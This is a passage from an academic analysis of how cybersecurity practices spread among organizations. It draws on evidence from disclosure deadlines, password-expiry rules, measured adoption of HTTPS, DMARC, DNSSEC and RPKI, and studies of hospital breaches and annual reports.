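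People took the practices with them when they changed jobs. Ken van Wyk joined CERT/CC in 1989, moved to the Defense Department four years later to help start a team there, and eventually founded a consultancy. Don Stikvoort and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski left the Dutch and German academic teams for private companies, which then helped build the profession's European institutions. By 1996, commercial firms made up 39 percent of FIRST's members. These careers are examples of the hiring that DiMaggio and Powell expected to make organizations alike.

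Training and conferences do the same on a larger scale. Carnegie Mellon, which hosted the first response team, ran a course for prospective, new and existing managers of such teams. The course notes, *Creating and Managing CSIRTs* (2004), cover everything from running a hotline to hiring staff. At the first workshop on incident response, in 1989, 79 people registered. The FIRST conference in Copenhagen in June 2025 drew over 1,000 experts from more than 100 countries, according to the Government of Montenegro's *CIRT Representatives at the 37th annual FIRST Conference in Copenhagen* (2025). Montenegro sent its team again in 2026, to Denver, where Carnegie Mellon also ran its 21st yearly meeting for national teams, according to the Montenegrin Cybersecurity Agency's *Representatives of The Cybersecurity Agency at the annual Conference of FIRST* (2026).

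Three other institutions carry practices between companies that never send anyone to FIRST:

- Information sharing and analysis centers let companies in one sector exchange warnings about attacks. A directive by President Clinton called for them in 1998, and the financial sector opened one in 1999. More than twenty sectors now have one. A center gives its members a common view of who is attacking them, so companies that react alike may be responding to the same warning.
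- The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) credential dates from 1994. Candidates need five years of relevant work, a pass in an exam on eight subject areas and an endorsement from someone the issuing body, ISC2, has already certified. More than 150,000 people held it in 2022. An exam needs right answers, which favors established practices over disputed ones.
- The CISO role began at Citicorp, which appointed Steve Katz in 1995 after hackers had broken into its payment system and tried to steal about $10 million. New York's financial regulator has required the firms it supervises to name a CISO since 2017. The job thus went from one bank's answer to a break-in to something that a proper financial company must have, much as civil service reform did in American cities.

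These dates and numbers show how many people had the chance to learn the same things, but not whether their employers then behaved alike. Testing that would require comparing, for example, companies that hired a CISSP holder with similar companies that did not.

Security professionals also challenge established practices. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, study the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs who argued that companies could no longer rely on defending the edge of their network because staff, partners and data were increasingly outside it. The mobile staff who resisted security rules in the multinational were an early sign of the same problem.

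### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

When an outside researcher finds a flaw in a vendor's software, the vendor wants time to fix it before anyone else hears of it. Customers remain exposed until then, and a vendor that nobody is watching may take a very long time. In the 1990s, some researchers published the full details immediately to force vendors to fix flaws, but this also informed attackers. The eventual compromise was a deadline, after which the researcher publishes whether or not the vendor is ready.

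In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, a period it judged fair, even if the vendor had no patch. It allowed exceptions for unusual cases. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, later tested whether publication makes vendors release patches sooner. They estimated that it raises the chance that a vendor that has not yet released a patch will do so at any given moment to nearly two and a half times its previous level.

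The 90-day disclosure deadline came from Google's Project Zero, a team launched in July 2014 to look for serious flaws in Google's and other companies' software. It gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, and Microsoft complained in public. A month later Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a fix on the way. Oliver would call Microsoft's response manipulation or bargaining. The response changed the norm for all vendors, including small ones that could not have won the same concession.

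Compliance since then has been high. Ryan Schoen, of Project Zero, reported in 2022 on the 376 flaws that the team had submitted to vendors under its deadline from 2019 to 2021:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed the flaw | 351 | 93.4% |
| Vendor decided not to fix it | 14 | 3.7% |
| Still unfixed at the time of the report | 11 | 2.9% |

The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, when only one flaw went past both the deadline and the grace period. This was faster than the deadline required, which may mean that vendors came to see prompt repair as normal. But vendors were also getting better at releasing updates over these years, partly because of attacks on their customers. They were mostly large companies, and they knew that Google would publish. A lone researcher who reports a flaw to a small manufacturer can't expect the same attention.

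Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline for vendors to fix flaws but has changed what it publishes and when. From 2020 it waited the full 90 days before publishing details, even if the vendor fixed the flaw sooner. In 2021 it switched to publishing 30 days after the fix if the vendor met the deadline, so that users had time to install it. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it announces the affected vendor and product, and the date the deadline expires, within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcements omit technical details and are meant to help companies that build the affected software into their own products, which often learn of a fix long after it exists.

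Other organizations adopted the idea of a deadline but did not agree on its length. CERT/CC stayed with 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, gives vendors 120. This fits Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge's distinction between compliance and convergence, since the organizations complied by moving toward a deadline but did not converge on the same one. If the pressure had been mainly to look like Google, more of them would probably have chosen 90 days.

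Some disclosure practices now spread as a condition of membership. Organizations can apply for the right to assign CVE numbers, the standard reference numbers for software flaws, but they must publish a disclosure policy in return. A vendor that wants control over how its own flaws are numbered therefore has to adopt part of the disclosure norm. The number of organizations with this right has grown from 26 to more than 500, according to FIRST's summary of a 2026 interview with Chris Butera, a senior US cybersecurity official.

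### Forced password changes

The case for making people change their passwords began with a calculation. The US Defense Department's *Password Management Guideline* (1985) gave the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime as

P = LR/G

where L is the password's lifetime, R is the number of guesses the attacker can make per day and G is the number of possible passwords. Halving the lifetime halves P, which makes frequent changes look worthwhile. But it also doubles the number of lifetimes in a year. Suppose an attacker can try 1 percent of all possible passwords every 90 days. If the user keeps one password for 360 days, the attacker has a 4 percent chance of finding it. If the user picks a new random password every 90 days, the chance of guessing at least one of the four is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94 percent.

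Changing a password can lock out someone who already has the old one. A thief who steals a password at a random time would lose access after 45 days on average, which is a long time for someone who intends to do damage. That figure also assumes that the old password gives no clue to the new one.

The rule nonetheless became standard. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote guidance recommending complicated passwords and regular changes, and it influenced policies far outside the government. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had wanted data on real passwords but could get hardly any, so he relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. He regretted much of what he had written. Auditors and consultants had passed on one official's best guess as established knowledge, and a company that questioned the rule would have found many respected organizations already following it.

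In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested the remaining assumption. They obtained scrambled copies of the passwords from more than 10,000 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose owners had been required to change their passwords every three months. For 7,752 accounts, they recovered at least one password that the owner had later replaced. They then wrote a program that tried the changes people tend to make to an old password, such as raising a number or swapping a letter for a symbol.

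Within five guesses, the program found the next password for 17 percent of these accounts. Many websites would not lock an account after so few guesses. With a copy of the scrambled password and unlimited guesses, the program found 41 percent of the new passwords within seconds. The sample favors people with weak passwords, since the researchers had to crack an earlier password to include an account. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, five guesses would still have opened about 13 percent of the total, and the forced change did very little to protect those users from an attacker.

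The evidence took a while to have an effect. Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, publicly questioned forced password changes in 2016. In June 2017 NIST revised its guidance to say that organizations should not require them without evidence that someone had obtained the password. In 2019 Microsoft removed the 60-day limit from its recommended settings for Windows, calling password expiry "ancient and obsolete". NIST's next revision, published in the summer of 2025, replaced "should not" with "shall not".

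Jonsson's study of mutual funds suggested that a profession may be the last to give up what it has taught. With regular password changes, however, academics and standard-writers within the security profession led the move away from the rule, and it survived among the people who check compliance. The 2022 version of the card companies' standard, PCI DSS, still requires a change every 90 days where a password is an account's only protection, unless the company continually assesses the risk of each login.

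The best count of how many organizations still require regular password changes comes from Germany, where the Federal Office for Information Security stopped recommending them in 2020. Eva Gerlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies*, surveyed companies three times after the change. In the last survey, of 80 companies in 2023, 45 percent of respondents said their company still had the requirement. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to over half. The researchers also recruited through the office's newsletter, whose readers were likely to hear of the change early, so the requirement is probably more common among German companies in general.

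Respondents gave two main reasons for keeping it. Some believed it made them more secure, and others said that somebody they had to satisfy still required it. Evidence could persuade the first group, and it has been available since 2010. A company in the second group may know the evidence and still be unable to act on it until its customer or auditor does. NIST's firmer wording will help only a little with that, because its password rules bind US federal agencies, and private companies and their auditors are free to keep using the old ones.

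## Measured adoption of internet security protocols

Internet scans avoid the self-reports and small samples that limit the evidence on password rules. They cover every address on a list of a million or more, and no company can decline to take part. Some projects also keep the results. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) tracks the email settings of a million popular domains through an archive of daily scans dating back to 2016.

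With dated records, researchers can set an adoption curve beside the dates of laws, price cuts and new rules and check whether it bends where it should. Four protocols have long enough records for this:

- HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site.
- DMARC, one of the email authentication protocols, lets a domain's owner instruct other mail servers what to do with messages that use the domain's name but fail the checks.
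- DNSSEC adds signatures to domain records, the internet's address book, so that a computer looking up a website can detect a forged answer.
- RPKI lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce routes to it. Other networks can then reject false announcements, which can send traffic to the wrong place.

| Protocol and measure | Earlier | Later |
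|---|---|---|
| HTTPS: share of page loads in the Chrome browser | 30–45% in 2015 | 97% to over 99% for public sites in 2025, depending on the operating system |
| DMARC: share of the top million domains with a record | 4.6% in 2017 | 46% in July 2026 |
| DNSSEC: share of domain names with signatures | 0.6% of .com names by about 2017 | 51% of Dutch names in 2022 |
| RPKI: share of routes with signatures (IPv4, the older address system) | 12.6% in 2019 | 60.3% in February 2026 |

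### HTTPS, free certificates and browser warnings

Ozment and Schechter (2006) report in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that the certificate a website needs to use HTTPS cost between $20 and almost $1,000. Visa and Mastercard already required online merchants to use HTTPS, and merchants and financial institutions widely did. But fewer than 300,000 certificates existed in total, compared with 40 million .com names, and there was little adoption beyond the merchants covered by the card companies' rule.

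Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent of page loads in Chrome in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, and then largely stopped rising. Free certificates and browser warnings may explain the increase. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, opened in late 2015 and issued free certificates automatically. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning users about unencrypted pages that collected passwords or card numbers. Chrome applied its "Not Secure" label to HTTP websites in general in 2018, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025).

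Neither of these started the rise. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) shows that Chrome's HTTPS share was already climbing in July 2014. Many large websites had switched after publicity about surveillance and tampering, and large websites account for much of what people load. The price of a certificate hardly matters to a company like Facebook, so the effect of free certificates should show up among small sites.

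HTTPS adoption among small websites probably sped up after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, although it had certainly begun earlier. Among roughly a million sites on the Alexa list, a ranking by traffic, the share that supported HTTPS rose from 30 to 40 percent between April 2016 and February 2017, an increase of a third in ten months. An earlier team, using a slightly different measure, had found a 23 percent increase in listed sites serving certificates over 2012 and 2013. Felt and colleagues credit the growth to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms such as Squarespace, which added support for HTTPS. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blamed slow adoption on technical complexity and poor economic incentives, and Let's Encrypt reduced both. However, *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, a 2016 study from Carnegie Mellon, found that only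 54 percent of domains used the certificates they had obtained.

The browser warnings are coercive pressure from a dominant platform, since a site that Chrome marks as unsafe may lose visitors. Their effect is harder to isolate. Most desktop browsing already ran over HTTPS by February 2017, a few weeks after the first warnings appeared. HTTPS use kept rising between then and 2020 as the warnings grew stronger, but free certificates also spread during those years. Every site faced both changes, so there is no comparison group.

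The plateau after 2020 suggests that the labels had limited effect. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, note that users can overlook the labels, which appear only after the insecure connection has happened. Google's engineers contacted the companies behind most of the remaining insecure visits and concluded that, for many of these companies, switching was not especially hard and "simply has not received attention". Neither cost nor resistance explains those cases. Chrome now asks users before it opens an insecure connection to a public site, a change that Google announced for all users on October 21, 2026. If inattention was the obstacle, the last few percent of insecure visits should fall quickly in the months after that date.

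### Two orders to adopt DMARC

*Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, published in 2018, reports scans of the Alexa top million domains in 2017. Only 4.6 percent of the domains had a DMARC record, and 0.6 percent had one with the strictest policy, "reject", which blocks messages that fail DMARC's checks. The other two policies are "quarantine", which sends those messages to the junk folder, and "none", which leaves the receiving server to handle them as it otherwise would. Since then, the US government and the large mailbox providers have ordered organizations to adopt DMARC, on different terms.

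The US Department of Homeland Security issued a directive, CISA's *BOD 18-01*, to federal civilian agencies on October 16, 2017. It gave them 90 days to publish a DMARC record with a policy of at least "none" and one year to move to "reject". The department scanned the agencies' systems itself, and each agency received a weekly report on the results, according to GAO (2020), the US government's auditor.

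According to eWeek's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*, 15 percent of executive-branch domains were at "reject" in January 2018. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018) found 74 percent of 1,144 federal domains at "reject" on October 15, the day before the deadline. Estimates of how many domains initially had a DMARC record of any kind differ. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) gives about 14 percent when the directive was issued and over 91 percent within eighteen months, while a federal official told MeriTalk that the share had risen from 20 to 87 percent in about a year.

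Part of the rise came before the directive. Among the top federal agencies, the number of sites with valid records nearly doubled between May and the end of October 2017, according to the Internet Society (2017), and only the last two weeks of that period followed the order. But the earlier trend would not have brought three-quarters of federal domains to "reject" within a year, and popular domains in general were nowhere near that share. The total somewhat overstates what the agencies achieved, because an agency can move a domain that sends no mail to "reject" in minutes, and most such domains had been moved. Of the 278 federal domains that still had no record or the policy "none", only 28 were defensive registrations, which an organization holds mainly to keep others from using them.

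In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring DMARC from organizations that send mail in bulk. Microsoft followed in May 2025, and in November 2025 Gmail went from warnings to refusing mail that breaks the rules. Although these are private companies, their pressure is as coercive as a law because an online shop that can't reach Gmail users loses many of its customers. All three providers accept the DMARC policy "none", as DMARCguard's *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026) and its companion article explain.

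DMARC Report (2026) counts valid records in three snapshots of 1.8 million popular domains by the vendor EasyDMARC. The count rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 858,782 in 2025, but only to 937,931 by early 2026. Berezin's daily data also show a jump in 2024. Vendors of DMARC services had good reason to advertise the new rules, as Lederle advertised tetracycline, and their advertising may explain some of the jump. The timing still suggests that companies were receptive because of the rules.

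| | US federal directive | Mailbox providers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Federal civilian agencies | Organizations that send bulk mail to the providers' users |
| Least that complies | "Reject", after one year | "None" |
| Domains with a record | 85% of federal domains in October 2018 | 52% of 1.8 million popular domains in early 2026 |
| Domains with a record that block or quarantine failing mail | 89% | 44% |

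The comparison isn't perfect, since a government can discipline its own agencies in ways that Google can't discipline a shop, and many of the 1.8 million domains send no bulk mail. But both authorities could check compliance automatically, and both got roughly what they asked for. Studies of decoupling suggest that it is rarer where somebody checks compliance, and the DMARC cases suggest that the check also has to cover the part of the practice that matters.

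### Records that block nothing

Anyone can see symbolic adoption of DMARC from outside an organization. Berezin's July 2026 scan found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record. Of these, 46.9 percent applied "quarantine" or "reject" to all their mail, while more than half published "none", which does not block any mail.

Not all of these "none" policies are for show, since a careful company collects reports for a while before it risks blocking its own mail. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, published in 2017, found that email administrators worried most about losing legitimate mail. CISA calls "none" a temporary setting that is meaningful only when combined with reporting, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that most organizations can move off it after six to eight weeks.

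A stricter test is therefore whether a domain with the policy "none" lists an address for reports. The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data, identical on 58,064 domains, is "none" with no reporting address. Another 32,682 domains have the same record without its final semicolon. Together these make up about a fifth of all records. They neither block forged mail nor collect the information needed to start blocking it, so their adoption is almost certainly symbolic. The identical wording suggests that people pasted them in from a guide. Some owners of the other "none" records are monitoring and others have forgotten about the policy, but a single scan can't distinguish the two groups.

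Berezin describes DMARC as adopted as a formality, and the share of records that enforce a policy fell by 0.44 percentage points over a month. Over nine years, however, the share rose from about 22 percent of the records in the Alexa million in 2017, or roughly 10,000 domains with a policy of "quarantine" or "reject", to 46.9 percent in 2026, or about 215,000 domains. The lists differ, but not enough to account for a twentyfold rise in domains. Adoption that began as a formality may later turn into protection, as Edelman found with employment equity laws. These figures can't show, though, whether the domains that adopted DMARC as a formality are the ones that later enforced it.

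Large companies have adopted DMARC most fully. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found records at 95 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, with more than 80 percent enforcing a policy. Among the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private US companies, 4,066 had records, but more than half of those were still set to "none". EasyDMARC sells help with enforcement, so it benefits from finding a shortage of it, but its overall share of 44 percent is close to Berezin's. Famous names attract more forgeries, and large companies have staff who can find every system that sends mail for them, so self-interest and capability could explain the gap at least as well as legitimacy does.

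### Why the first adopters gain so little

Some security protocols are worth little to a company that adopts them alone. Ozment and Schechter put this into a model. Suppose that a share x of all users has adopted a protocol, that it is worth M to each user once everybody has, and that each new adopter adds a bit less than the one before. One formula with this shape is

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

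A user adopts when the benefit B(x) exceeds the cost c. Setting the two equal gives the tipping point, the share of users that must adopt before others will follow without a push:

x* = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

If M is 3 and c is 1, the tipping point is 9 percent. If everyone adopted, each user would get a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, but below 9 percent nobody has a reason to adopt. Every user in this model has the same threshold, so a group has to adopt together, whereas Granovetter's industry of companies with different thresholds contains one that will go first. A subsidy that halves the cost would lower the tipping point to about 3 percent.

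Protocols that prove who sent a message face a further obstacle. Ozment and Schechter imagine that Bob receives an unsigned email that claims to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, Bob should throw it away. If she doesn't, he should read it, and he has no safe way of knowing which is true. Bob can reject all unsigned mail, but then he loses contact with everyone who hasn't adopted the protocol. Suppose this loss is 3 when no one else has adopted and shrinks steadily to zero as others join. The condition becomes

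ln(1 + Qx) > 1 + 3(1 − x)

and the tipping point rises from 9 to about 53 percent. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why authentication can stall where other protocols would spread.

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to overcome the obstacle: requiring everyone to adopt the protocol, requiring some users to adopt it, bundling it with something useful, designing it to benefit a single organization that uses it internally, coordinating adoption by a group, and subsidizing adoption. SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers, spread easily because people mostly use it to reach their own organization's machines.

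DMARC got around Bob's problem by letting Alice's domain publish an instruction to reject mail that fails the checks. The benefit depends on how many receiving servers follow that instruction. A few companies' decisions affect many domains, because Google and Microsoft now receive the mail of 38.6 percent of the domains in Berezin's data that accept mail. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* argued in 2017 that DMARC needed a critical mass and outside incentives to reach it, and suggested that large email providers might impose the protocol on sensitive domains such as banks. In 2024, large providers imposed it on bulk senders of every kind.

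### DNSSEC as a test of critical mass

Ozment and Schechter's paper is mainly about DNSSEC. Signing a domain's records protects only people whose software checks signatures, and checking helps only if the domain has signed. They expected that a US government mandate for its own agencies, bundling with other protocols, and subsidized software would be enough for "widespread adoption" by those who would benefit, though they would not say how soon.

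For most of the internet, their forecast was wrong for at least a decade. *Security of Alerting Authorities in the WWW*, a study from 2020, cites an earlier measurement that found DNSSEC on 0.6 percent of .com names and 1.0 percent of .org names. In its own sample of domains belonging to US bodies that issue emergency alerts, less than 4 percent had DNSSEC. Even among the .gov names in the sample, the share was under 10 percent, compared with about 90 percent in an earlier sample of selected government organizations. The difference is probably because the federal mandate binds federal agencies, while many emergency alerts come from states, counties and cities. If so, the mandate worked where it applied but led almost no one else to adopt DNSSEC, as the model predicts for a group too small to reach the tipping point.

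A few countries adopted DNSSEC at far higher rates. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, published in 2022, identifies discounts as the main driver and points to the Czech, Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch national domains. In the Dutch domain, 51 percent of names were signed. A registry, the organization that runs a domain such as .nl, sells names through dealers called registrars. If the registry charges less for signed names, a registrar that manages records for thousands of customers can sign all their names and keep the difference.

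Price is a simpler explanation than critical mass for the contrast between .nl, where 51 percent of names were signed, and .com, where about 1 percent were. People all over the world look up names in both, using much the same software, so the benefit of signing should not differ that much. Dutch internet providers may check signatures more often than most, which would help .nl somewhat, but the price differed directly. Ozment and Schechter had warned that a higher price for signed names would reduce adoption, and the discounts applied the same logic in reverse. They also expected registrars to wait until customers asked for DNSSEC, but the discounts gave registrars a reason to sign names even if customers didn't know about it.

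### Signed routes

RPKI has the same two-sided problem. *SoK*, a 2024 review of RPKI security, calls it circular because operators don't deploy the system when too few others have, which keeps it rare. In 2019, about 12.6 percent of IPv4 address blocks had signatures. On May 1, 2024, the majority of IPv4 routes did, according to *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024). APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) puts the share at 60.3 percent in February 2026, up about six points in a year.

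That is about seven points a year until 2024 and about six since. If adoption depended entirely on passing a tipping point, the rate would change more sharply, although so few dated measurements could miss such a change. The size of the adopters probably matters more than their number. False announcements don't travel far when a few of the largest networks reject them. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that they now rarely reach more than a third of the internet. A small operator that signs its routes today gets this protection at once, whatever its neighbors do.

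Normative pressure is easiest to find in routing security. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman 2026), a slide deck presented for the North American address registry, credits recent growth to education and outreach in the technical community, a normative cause, and to requirements by service providers, a coercive one. Participants in MANRS, a program in which network operators commit to routing-security practices, had signed 71 percent of their routes in 2024, when the world average was just over half. But operators who join already care about routing security, so membership may reflect their commitment more than cause it.

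The largest recent jump in route signing came from China's national registry and had little to do with persuasion of this kind. Between April and July 2026, the share of China's routes with signatures rose from 4 to 81 percent because the registry published authorizations for the country's major carriers. One authorization for China Mobile's main network grew from 69 entries to 19,975. The state is the most likely source of the decision, though Kentik reports no order. The change raised the share for the whole Asia-Pacific region from 55 to 77 percent. It must also account for part of the latest global record, which Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) reports as 67.43 percent of all routes on June 29.

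### Counting domains and counting decisions

China's carriers show the main weakness of this evidence. A scan counts routes and domains, but a handful of people may have decided for thousands of them. Suppose ten hosting firms each run 100 of the 1,000 sites on a list, and switch on HTTPS one after another over ten years. The scan would record 1,000 adoptions, and a researcher who fitted the Bass model to the curve could find strong imitation among the sites, even though the owners did not copy one another and many did not know about the change.

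A single company can decide whether many domains adopt a protocol. Publishing platforms switch their sites to HTTPS, registrars sign names with DNSSEC in bulk, and a small number of domains obtained a large share of the early Let's Encrypt certificates. Adoption of email protocols also varies by provider. In a 2026 sample from the Internet Society, 58.1 percent of all domains had DMARC records. After an adjustment for popularity, the figure was 89.4 percent for domains whose mail Microsoft 365 handles and 80.6 percent for those that use Google Workspace. Microsoft and Google may prompt their customers to publish records, or the companies that pay for these services may already be better organized. In both cases, the decisions of domain owners who share a provider can't be treated as independent.

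One company can also own hundreds of domains, many of them unused. In February 2017, Google owned twenty of the hundred most popular sites. Adoption percentages therefore depend heavily on which sites or domains are counted. Felt and colleagues found HTTPS on 87 percent of the top hundred sites, 40 percent of the top million and 10 percent of all the web servers that answered a scan of the internet. DMARC adoption was 52 percent among EasyDMARC's 1.8 million domains but 30.4 percent among the 5.49 million that DMARCguard scanned. In an extreme case, North Korea has signed all four of its routes, while South Korea has signed almost none of its own.

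Measuring users instead of sites has the same problem. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search on Google and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10 percent of her page loads use HTTPS. The other goes back to Google after each result, so 50 percent of his page loads use HTTPS.

Dated curves also make some causes of adoption easier to detect than others. Researchers can look for a bend at the date of a price cut, a directive or a platform's new rule. Professional training and imitation work gradually, so they could account for much of the steady growth between bends without leaving a mark that scans could identify. This helps explain why every clear bend in these four curves goes back to cost or coercion. Researchers can test the influence of peers directly with field experiments, using the same scans to see who makes changes.

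## Company records: breaches, disclosures and certificates

A scan can show that a company has turned on a protocol, but not whether the company keeps intruders out. Breach notices come closer to showing this. Researchers can match them with records of what each organization had installed to study whether more security technology led to fewer breaches, and whether symbolic adopters fared worse than substantive ones.

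### Breaches at more than 5,000 hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. Federal rules require hospitals to protect patient data but let them choose the technology, which gives them some freedom in how seriously they take the requirement. The number of hospitals with complete data grew from 3,998 to 5,882, about 80 percent of US hospitals. Each year, Angst and colleagues counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners. The average rose from one in 2005 to 4.6 in 2012. They also found 938 data breaches at these hospitals in public lists.

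No database records whether a hospital adopts a practice symbolically or substantively, so Angst and colleagues inferred it with a growth mixture model. This kind of model assumes that a population contains hidden groups, called latent classes, that change in different ways over time. For each class, it estimates how likely a breach was at the start and how that likelihood changed each year. It also estimates the probability that each hospital belongs to each class. Angst and colleagues specified two classes, which they called symbolic and substantive, and tested which kinds of hospital were more likely to be in the symbolic class.

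| Characteristic of the hospital | Estimated change in the odds of being in the symbolic class |
|---|---|
| For-profit | About 80 times higher |
| Religious affiliation | About twice as high |
| Twice as old | 45% higher |
| Twice as many beds | 28% lower |
| Teaching hospital | 85% lower |
| One more hospital in the same health system | 2% lower |
| One more point on an index of rare, advanced IT | 7% lower |

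Angst and colleagues had expected more security technology to reduce breaches, but across all hospitals it was associated with more breaches. In the symbolic class, this link grew stronger every year, with a slope of 0.06 (p = 0.05). In the substantive class, the slope was 0.02 and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They concluded that symbolic adoption makes spending on security less effective, and that substantive adoption takes at least a year to show its value.

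### What the two classes might be

The model grouped hospitals by their breaches, and the classes were named afterwards. No one checked whether staff in the symbolic class shared passwords or ignored alerts. A hospital that took security seriously but was poor, badly managed or unlucky could have had the same breach record and ended up in the same class.

The characteristics in the table are meant to support the names, because institutional theory gives reasons to expect symbolic adoption at, for example, older hospitals. But most of these characteristics also fit other explanations. Older hospitals have older computer systems, and smaller ones have less money and fewer IT staff. Angst and colleagues had predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, because security is remote from their main mission. When they found the opposite, they reasoned that teaching and research require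 good systems. Both arguments are plausible, so this characteristic does little to test the theory.

The symbolic class must also be small. In the model, a hospital with average security technology was about 38 percentage points more likely to have a breach in 2013 if it was in the symbolic class than if it was in the substantive one. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, or 2 percent, had a breach that year. If every hospital in the symbolic class had at least a 38 percent chance of a breach, the class could contain only about 320 hospitals. The model may therefore have identified only a few hundred hospitals with breaches late in the period, which would not show that American hospitals divide into two styles of adoption.

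Some of those breaches were probably the same event counted more than once. When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted it at every member hospital, because most of the hospitals used a shared index of patients. A breach at a chain of 100 hospitals would therefore count as 100 breaches. An earlier study that did not count this way found 234 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515. Their yearly totals also rise from 9 to 202 and then fall to 37, as they would if a few large chains dominated the count. This way of counting might help explain the very large estimate for for-profit hospitals, although it fits less well with the finding that members of smaller systems were more often in the symbolic class.

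The estimates don't clearly support the conclusion about spending, either. In the model, the effect of one more security technology on the logarithm of the odds of a breach, t years after 2005, is

substantive class: 0.38 + 0.02t

symbolic class: −0.12 + 0.06t

In 2013, when t is 8, the effects are 0.54 in the substantive class and 0.36 in the symbolic class. Each additional technology was therefore associated with 72 percent higher odds of a breach in the substantive class and 43 percent higher odds in the symbolic class. This association was stronger in the substantive class in every year of the study, and at these rates of change the symbolic class would not overtake it until 2018. The two classes had very different breach rates by 2013 mainly because each had its own underlying trend, which the model used to tell them apart.

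The difference between the two slopes is also uncertain, at 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.03 if the estimates are independent. Only one slope is statistically significant, but that isn't evidence that the two differ. Angst and colleagues did test the difference between the classes' predicted breach rates and found it significant from 2006 on, but the model had formed the classes from those rates.

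Hospitals with more security technology might report more breaches for more ordinary reasons. Larger hospitals have more records to steal and more money for security, and the model uses size only to predict a hospital's class, not to adjust the link between technology and breaches. Hospitals with better monitoring also find more of their breaches. Intrusion detection is one of the ten technologies, and Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organizations discover only one breach in ten. Angst and colleagues also suggest that publicity about advanced defenses could attract hackers who want to boast. To check whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, the researchers compared purchases in one year with breaches in another, and the results hardly changed.

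The study does show that the number of technologies a hospital has installed is a poor guide to how well it is protected. This is a problem for any research that measures security by what an organization has bought, whether or not it bought them for show.

### Copying in annual reports

Most companies never announce a breach, but all companies listed in the United States publish an annual report. Jeyaraj and Zadeh analyzed the reports of 87 large organizations and their competitors. They applied topic modeling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to appear together and scores each document on each group. They used the scores to measure the companies' responses to security threats and the three institutional pressures, then ran a regression to see which pressures predicted the responses.

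Mimetic pressure was significant throughout, coercive pressure in the near term, and normative pressure in the long term. The order of the last two makes sense because a law usually has a compliance deadline, while training and job moves take years to change what companies do.

The result for mimetic pressure conflicts with most surveys of security managers, which found little or no effect of copying. Surveys may miss copying because managers don't notice it or prefer not to admit it, whereas a company's published text doesn't depend on managers' answers. But a company can copy a competitor's description of its security much more easily than the security itself. Lawyers who draft annual reports often read other companies' reports first, so the reports can become more alike even if the companies' defenses do not.

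Competitors also write about the same attacks, so their reports could become more alike even if none of them read the others'. The study is therefore better evidence that companies in an industry come to describe security similarly than that they imitate one another.

### When a competitor has a breach

A breach has a date, so researchers can compare the company's competitors before and after the breach. *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches* (Haislip, Kolev and colleagues, 2019) covers 353 breaches by outsiders between January 2010 and March 2018. After a breach, a competitor's share price could rise because some customers may switch to it, or fall because investors may decide that the whole industry is in danger.

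Over the three days around a breach announcement, the shares of other companies in the same industry lost an average of 0.13 percent more than market movements would predict. The loss was small for each company, but there were about 33 such companies per breach, with an average value of $3.35 billion, so together they lost about $148 million. Auditors also charged these competitors higher fees in the year of the breach. The loss at the breached companies themselves was mostly not statistically significant. Haislip and colleagues found that this contrast is partly due to sample size, since there are many more competitors than breached companies.

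These costs give every company in the industry its own reason to improve its security. If the companies all hire the same kind of specialist the following year, they may be responding to the same worried investors and auditors rather than copying one another.

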